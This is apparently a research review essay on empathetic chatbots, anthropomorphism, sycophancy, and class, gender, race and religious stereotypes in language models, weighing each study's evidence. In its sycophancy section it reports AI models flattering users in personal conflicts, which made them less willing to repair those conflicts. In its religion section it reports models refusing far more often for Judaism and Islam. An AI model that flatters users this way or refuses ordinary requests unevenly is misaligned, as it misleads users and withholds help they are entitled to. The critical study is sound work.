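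Later experiments support the first part of the argument better than the second. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot more human-like and compared reactions across countries. People in every country saw it as more human, but they did not always trust it or engage with it more. A design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Human-like design is therefore not a reliable sign of misplaced trust, and warnings drawn mostly from English-language research may not apply everywhere.

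Some evidence also suggests that people who want company are more prone to anthropomorphism. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for three weeks or to do an activity without AI. According to PRISM's *AI Companions*, people with a stronger desire for social connection saw such chatbots as more human, and this perception helped explain how the chats affected their social lives.

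Researchers have also begun to label human-like cues systematically. *Not What, But How* (2026) defines nine, including claims to a personal history, expressions of desire, and validation of the user's feelings. Such a scheme can measure how often an LLM validates users' feelings, but not whether the validation helps them.

### The argument against empathetic chatbots

Alba Curry and Amanda Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, argue that it often will not. They published the paper at a conference in 2023, when many NLP researchers were trying to make chatbots more empathetic in order to keep users engaged. Their main objection is to chatbots that try to change how people feel, for instance by calming anger or encouraging pride. The argument runs roughly as follows:

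1. Emotions show people what they value and move them to act. If your boss denies a colleague a promotion because of her gender, your anger may lead you to write a letter of complaint.
2. Soothing or encouraging an emotion therefore has consequences. If a chatbot calms you down, you may never write the letter.
3. Whether an emotion deserves encouragement depends on the situation and the person. Pride in a nephew's maths results is misplaced if he cheated. A good friend might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves, but discourage pride in someone arrogant.
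4. A chatbot does not understand emotions and has no sound values by which to make this judgement.
5. If it gets the judgement wrong, it cannot take responsibility.

They conclude that "emotional regulation has no place in conversational AI".

The first three premises are persuasive, and they apply to human friends as well. The argument depends most on the fourth, which combines two claims. One is that a chatbot cannot feel empathy. This matters for honesty, but less for the consequences, since a person who feels nothing can still give good comfort. The other is that a chatbot cannot tell whether an emotion is justified. This is a claim about ability, so better systems could prove it at least partly wrong. Cercas Curry's later finding that LLMs reproduce stereotypes about who feels which emotions is one reason to distrust their judgement. Another is that a chatbot often gets only one side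 of a story, from someone it barely knows, and a more capable model has the same problem.

The conclusion is also stronger than the authors' limitations section supports. They accept there that validating emotions may be helpful in psychotherapy and education. If so, an outright ban goes too far, and the question is when and how a chatbot should validate emotions.

### Whether feeling heard helps

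Supporters of empathetic chatbots argue that people may benefit from feeling heard, even by a machine. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) sets out this view, along with a warning about chatbots that are too empathetic. Supporters argue that human empathy is limited, biased and often in short supply, whereas an AI system can offer support without tiring, and they cite the psychologist Paul Bloom's criticism of human empathy. Curry and Cercas Curry also cite Bloom's criticism, but as a reason to consider whether chatbots should aim for a more detached compassion.

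People often rate LLM replies as more empathetic than human ones. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because LLMs have learned a formula people like. They looked for ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said, in 3,265 LLM replies and 1,290 human ones. A single template matched 83–90% of the LLM replies, while the human replies varied more. This result fits the worry that chatbots validate people by default, though a reply that follows a template can still suit the situation.

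The comfort also depends on who people think is speaking. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes experiments in which people found a reply less empathetic if they suspected AI had helped write it. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human. But people can find a chatbot comforting without being deceived. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded AI empathy as a simulation, but one said you can "fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting.

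The comfort does not seem to last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested versions of a model adjusted to seek or avoid a personal relationship with users. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. After a month, the two versions did not differ measurably in their effects on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). These results are evidence against both a lasting benefit and general psychological harm from a month of using such a chatbot. However, broad questionnaires about loneliness and depression would not show whether someone had dropped a justified complaint.

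Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because it was associated with less human contact. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have used one more. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for this.

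The closest test of the 2022 argument comes from research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. In the experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. After talking to a sycophantic model, they were less willing to repair the conflict than after talking to a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect.

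This is good evidence for the second premise, that validation has consequences. It also shows why user ratings are a poor guide to whether a reply has helped. However, sycophancy is not the same as empathy, because a chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that they were right. The non-sycophantic model also discussed the other person's perspective more often, so a chatbot does not have to take the user's side. The experiments therefore support the rule that a chatbot should not approve of a person's reaction just because they have expressed it, which is narrower than the rule Curry and Cercas Curry propose.

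### Who prefers empathetic advice

Cercas Curry returned to the subject in *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), a study of what readers like. It reanalysed ratings from an earlier project in which people compared pairs of LLM replies to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. The roughly 200 participants, most of them British, made more than 1,300 comparisons and filled in a questionnaire on how well they understand other people's feelings and how strongly they share them. The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are now well out of date.

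Claude 3 Opus came first overall. Llama 3 70B came fifth, but it ranked in the top two among people with high empathy, as Qwen1.5-110B did among people with low empathy. Participants called Llama's replies emotionally intelligent in 82% of their evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen. In the sample reply the researchers examined, nearly half of Llama's answer expressed compassion, and the advice came after. Yet across all its replies, Llama used fewer emotional words than any other model, so participants were evidently responding to more than vocabulary.

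The differences between countries are less reliable. Only 26 participants were American, and the study reports their empathy inconsistently. They have higher empathy scores than the British participants in the results table, but the discussion describes the British as more empathetic and uses this to help explain their preferences.

The study by Wang and colleagues weakens one practical reason for making every chatbot empathetic, because some people preferred plain advice. It largely does not address the ethical argument against empathetic chatbots. Curry and Cercas Curry were concerned with how validation affects people, while Wang and colleagues asked which replies readers preferred, and those readers were judging advice about someone else's problem.

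Wang and colleagues suggest adapting a chatbot's tone to each user's traits, including their level of empathy. This fits poorly with the earlier paper, where a friend also adapts to the person, but by considering what would be good for them. Someone who enjoys validation may sometimes need a friend to withhold it, but a chatbot that follows their preferences would give them more.

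## Social class and emotional stereotypes in language models

In the 1960s the linguist William Labov asked clerks in New York department stores where to find items sold on the fourth floor, and noted whether they pronounced the Rs when they answered "fourth floor". The higher the store's status, the more Rs he heard. Linguists have studied how class affects speech ever since. Cercas Curry argues that NLP researchers have mostly not studied this, and that their tools work worse for people of lower status.

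### A neglected subject

Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "income". Of the 78 results, 20 remained after they removed papers that mentioned class only in passing (their table lists 21). The abstract criticises most of these papers for only recording annotators' backgrounds, which is harsher than the body of the paper supports. Three papers collected such information without using it and four dealt with technology for poorer countries, but the rest studied how language varies with status. The bigger problems are how few papers there are and how crudely they measure class. Nine used income, five used education, and one used restaurant prices.

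Cercas Curry and colleagues describe class as a ranking of groups that differ in power and prestige. In their view, income, education and wealth all affect a person's place in it, but none determines it alone. For example, a plumber can earn more than a lecturer without most people placing the plumber in a higher class. The researchers draw on the Great British Class Survey, which asked more than 160,000 people about three kinds of "capital": their money and property, the social standing of people they know, and their cultural activities, such as going to the theatre or football matches. The survey found seven classes, from an elite to a "precariat".

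People's own sense of their social position also matters, and the MacArthur scale measures it by asking them to place themselves on a ladder with the most privileged at the top. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend asking participants for objective details where possible, or at least for their place on the ladder, which is less intrusive than asking about salary. Researchers who can do neither should report a substitute, as *ConvAbuse* did with education and university prestige.

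Cercas Curry's three later studies of class measure it differently. One uses the class of television characters, another uses people's place on the social ladder, and the third uses the topics people post about. This makes the results hard to compare, one of the problems *Impoverished Language Technology* identified.

### Testing language tools on television characters

Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues used fiction in *Classist Tools* (2024) because they knew of no suitable collection of real speech that recorded the speakers' class. Fictional characters also have no privacy to protect, and writers usually give them a clear social position. The team labelled 19 television shows and films by the class, race and region of the main characters. *The Sopranos* and *Trainspotting* represented the lower class, for example, and *Arrested Development* and *The Crown* the upper class. The paper reports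 95,000 utterances, but the figures in its summary table add up to about 83,000.

For the first task, speech recognition, the researchers ran three systems on the soundtracks and counted how many words differed from the subtitles. The systems made fewer errors on American shows about people of higher status and on shows with mostly white characters. The trend was strongest for Wav2Vec2, the oldest of the three. However, if subtitlers tidy up non-standard speech, a system that transcribes it faithfully will seem to make mistakes, and the researchers checked only a sample of the subtitles.

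The second task was language modelling, which they measured by perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. Earlier research had found that models do better on prompts with low perplexity. The table gives the averages for American shows.

| Race of characters | Class | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Lower | 329 |
| Black | Middle to upper | 260 |
| White | Lower | 275 |
| White | Lower to middle | 343 |
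| White | Middle | 229 |
| White | Middle to upper | 206 |
| White | Upper | 302 |

The researchers conclude that lower status goes with higher perplexity. This holds for the Black characters and for most comparisons between the white ones, and several of the differences are statistically significant. But the upper-class white characters had higher perplexity than the lower-class ones. *Arrested Development* is the only American show in that upper-class group, so the figure may reflect the peculiarities of one comedy. The figures that support the conclusion have the same problem, because *Big Little Lies* alone represents the white middle class and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* the better-off Black characters. Over the whole dataset, the model Mistral-7B's average perplexity was only slightly higher for lower-class shows (295) than for upper-class ones (288).

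For the third task, the researchers ran four popular grammar correctors on the dialogue. All four changed upper-class lines least. One averaged 1.1 edits per upper-class line and 2.5 per lower-class line, though the classes in between followed no clear order. The researchers also report that the tools corrected lower-class characters more often, but they describe this as a count of corrected utterances. More than half of the utterances come from lower-class or lower-middle-class shows, so a count would show this pattern even if the tools treated everyone alike.

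In *Trainspotting*, a character says "So, I'm off the skag", using a slang word for heroin. One correction tool changed this to "So, I'm off the grid". The original sentence was grammatical, and the change removed both the slang and the meaning.

Cercas Curry and colleagues cite research that found important similarities between television dialogue and ordinary conversation, and they note that *The Wire* reportedly hired mainly people from Baltimore. But a script records what its writers think a class sounds like, which may differ from real speech. Writers who exaggerate will make the gaps look too large, while writers who soften a dialect for a national audience will make them look too small. The choice of stories also matters, since most of the shows about Black Americans on the researchers' initial list revolved around the drug trade. The researchers also could not reliably tell who was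 speaking, so they scored whole episodes or films, which meant grouping the servants in *Downton Abbey* with the family they serve.

Research on real speakers gives the speech recognition results some support. Weilinghoff (2025) cites studies in which speech recognition systems made more errors with African American Vernacular English than with General American, and did worse with accents from Newcastle, Liverpool, Bradford and Belfast than with southern English ones. These studies concern race and region, so they make a class effect plausible but do not demonstrate one. *Classist Tools* is best read as a pilot study, and the language models it used date from 2023 and are now far out of date.

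### What people of different classes ask chatbots

For *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, nearly all in Britain and the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants placed themselves on the ladder, and the researchers treated steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. The researchers also asked participants for their last ten chatbot requests and collected 6,482 prompts.

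Participants who placed themselves in a higher social class used chatbots more often. Middle-class and upper-class participants used them more for work, study, and tasks such as writing, coding and analysing data. Lower-class participants used them more for entertainment, brainstorming, general conversation and general knowledge. Differences in equipment may explain some of this. Nearly equal shares of each class used a smartphone every day, but better-off participants were more likely to use laptops and tablets daily.

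All three classes asked about money, but in different ways. One lower-class participant wanted to know the best way to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked "how long should I invest for?" The wording of the prompts differed too:

| Measure | Lower | Middle | Upper | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Yes, between lower and upper |
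| Concreteness (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Yes, between upper and the others |
| Prompts with greetings or polite phrases | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% | No |
| Prompts with jargon such as "generate" | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% | No |

The paper's abstract presents lower-status people's greater use of "hello" and "thank you" as a sign that they humanise chatbots more. But the difference is about two prompts in a hundred and could easily be due to chance, so it only weakly supports the worry in *Mirages* that some groups are especially prone to anthropomorphism.

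The difference in length is much larger. Bassignana and colleagues speculate that upper-class people need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but their own vocabulary measures showed no significant difference between the classes. The tasks may explain part of the difference in length, since a request for a job application letter usually needs more detail than a question about which wine goes with tuna, and the averages mix all kinds of requests. The difference in concreteness is significant but tiny, at 0.09 points on a five-point scale.

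Asking people to place themselves in a class is better than guessing a character's class, but people tend to compare themselves with their peers and put themselves near the middle. Those who answer surveys for about £9 an hour and put themselves near the top may have little in common with the elite of the Great British Class Survey. Some participants may also have used a chatbot to invent their ten prompts.

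The survey shows who uses chatbots and for what, but not whether some people get worse answers. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that standard tests would miss such a difference. Many of these tests cover tasks that better-off users request more often, such as mathematics and summarising. These tasks have checkable answers, so they are easier to score than open-ended conversation.

### Whether LLMs adapt to class

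In a 2026 study, Bassignana and colleagues gathered 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos, and divided them into lower and upper status. They gave four LLMs (GPT-5, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3) the first 25 words of each text and asked them to complete it. They compared the completions with the originals on 94 measures of style, such as word length and the share of pronouns.

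They tried three instructions. The first only asked for a completion. The second also asked the model to keep the same style, tone and diction, which made little difference. The third also gave the writer's socioeconomic status as lower or upper. On Reddit, 31 of the 94 measures differed significantly between the two groups of people. The table shows three of them.

| Measure | People's posts | Models not told the class | Models told the class |
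|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | More common in upper-status posts | Largely the same difference | A larger difference |
| Word length | Longer words in upper-status posts | Similar for both groups | Shorter than real lower-status posts, longer than real upper-status ones |
| Words used only once | More common in lower-status posts | Difference missing | Difference reversed by Mistral and Qwen |

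The models matched people's use of determiners fairly well without being told anything about class. They showed the class difference in word length only when the instruction mentioned class, and then all four exaggerated it. The researchers call such results "caricature".

Twenty-five words are not much to judge a style by, so the researchers also gave Gemma up to 80 words of some Reddit posts. This barely improved the match. At 80 words, Gemma matched the upper-status posts more closely than the lower-status ones. The claim that LLMs imitate upper-status style better is based on this result, which comes from one model and one website. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

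A more serious problem is that they inferred class from the Reddit forums people used, without knowing anyone's income, education or occupation. Lower-status posts came from forums about poverty and thrift, such as r/povertyfinance and r/Frugal, and upper-status posts mostly from forums about pastimes such as golf, sailing and opera. To exclude casual visitors, they kept only people who had been active at least ten times and in at least three of the forums on a list. That shows a lasting interest in a subject, but it doesn't establish class, since plenty of people with modest incomes play tennis and some wealthy people are frugal.

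Topic can also affect style directly. Someone asking how to pay the rent will probably write "I" more often than someone comparing golf clubs, whatever their class. The researchers argue that their measures capture structure and are unaffected by subject matter, but they did not test this by comparing rich and poor people writing about the same thing.

They checked whether upper-status texts were harder to read, as earlier research would predict. On Reddit they were slightly harder, requiring an average school grade of 7.18, compared with 7.04 for lower-status posts. On YouTube, six of the seven readability scores showed no significant difference, and the seventh showed the opposite of the predicted effect. This may be because the formulas suit writing better than speech, but the YouTube groups still lack independent support.

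The study shows that LLMs adapt only partly to the style of different online communities, and whether they adapt to social class remains uncertain. There is stronger evidence that naming the class has an effect, because the second and third instructions used the same texts and differed only in whether they named it. The models associate "lower socioeconomic status" with shorter words, whoever wrote the original posts. Researchers who use LLMs to simulate survey participants may therefore get a stereotype when they tell a model to answer as a poor person.

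### Changing only the person's identity

Cercas Curry has used the same kind of comparison to study emotional stereotypes. For *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues had a model take on the persona of a woman and name the emotion she would feel during events such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", then do the same as a man. If the model answers "sadness" for the woman and "anger" for the man, the difference points to gender, because the event is the same. A single pair of answers could be chance, so such studies look for a pattern over many events.

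All five LLMs they tested showed this pattern, which followed familiar stereotypes. The researchers suggest that LLMs could help scholars study these stereotypes, but they question using the same models to predict how real people feel. That doubt is harder to establish, because telling a model to play a woman may prompt a stereotype that it would not apply to a woman describing her own situation. The paper first appeared in March 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

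A later study by another team found much less bias. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed no significant differences between genders. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a difference on one emotion, and LLaMA on two. The researchers treat these four results as bias, but they ran 155 tests, of which about eight would normally be significant by chance.

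These results do not refute the 2024 study. Herbert and colleagues asked how someone else felt, without giving the model a persona, and their descriptions included details of the person's surroundings and actions. Models may rely on stereotypes mainly when the prompt includes little else about a person. Their statistical test also treated the two versions of each description as unrelated, which makes small differences harder to detect. Still, the results are a reason not to assume the 2024 findings apply to current models or to every way of asking.

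In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) changed the person's religion instead. The models described the main religions of the United States and Europe in more varied ways, but strongly stereotyped Hinduism and Buddhism. They refused to answer far more often for Judaism and Islam. The researchers see this as stigma and blame cultural bias and a shortage of NLP research on religion, much of which deals with toxic language. Safety training meant to prevent offensive answers may also be a cause, but the uneven refusals would still be a problem because Jewish and Muslim users would get less help than others.

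Religion also makes the method's results harder to interpret. As Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out, religions teach values and encourage certain emotions, so some differences between believers may be real. A model that gave everyone the same answer would miss them. In a 2024 review, several of the same researchers had criticised NLP for assuming that everyone experiences emotions in the same way. Comparing a model's answers across identities can show that it treats people differently, but researchers need evidence about real believers to tell whether it describes them accurately.

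The most recent of the three studies, *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025), added photographs. It combined about 2,100 events with 400 photographs of faces and tested four open-source models that accept both text and images. The faces were neutral, so the models could not infer the emotion from the person's expression. The models reproduced racial stereotypes whether race was conveyed by words or by a photograph, though the effect of words was particularly noticeable. Their answers were also more skewed for people with darker skin.

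Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, found a similar effect of words in a different task. Models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. That study shares its first author with *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, so it is not independent confirmation. Lee et al. (2025) provide some outside support. They found that such models' accuracy in understanding emotions varied with race, gender and age group, but a model can be less accurate for one group without following a stereotype about it.
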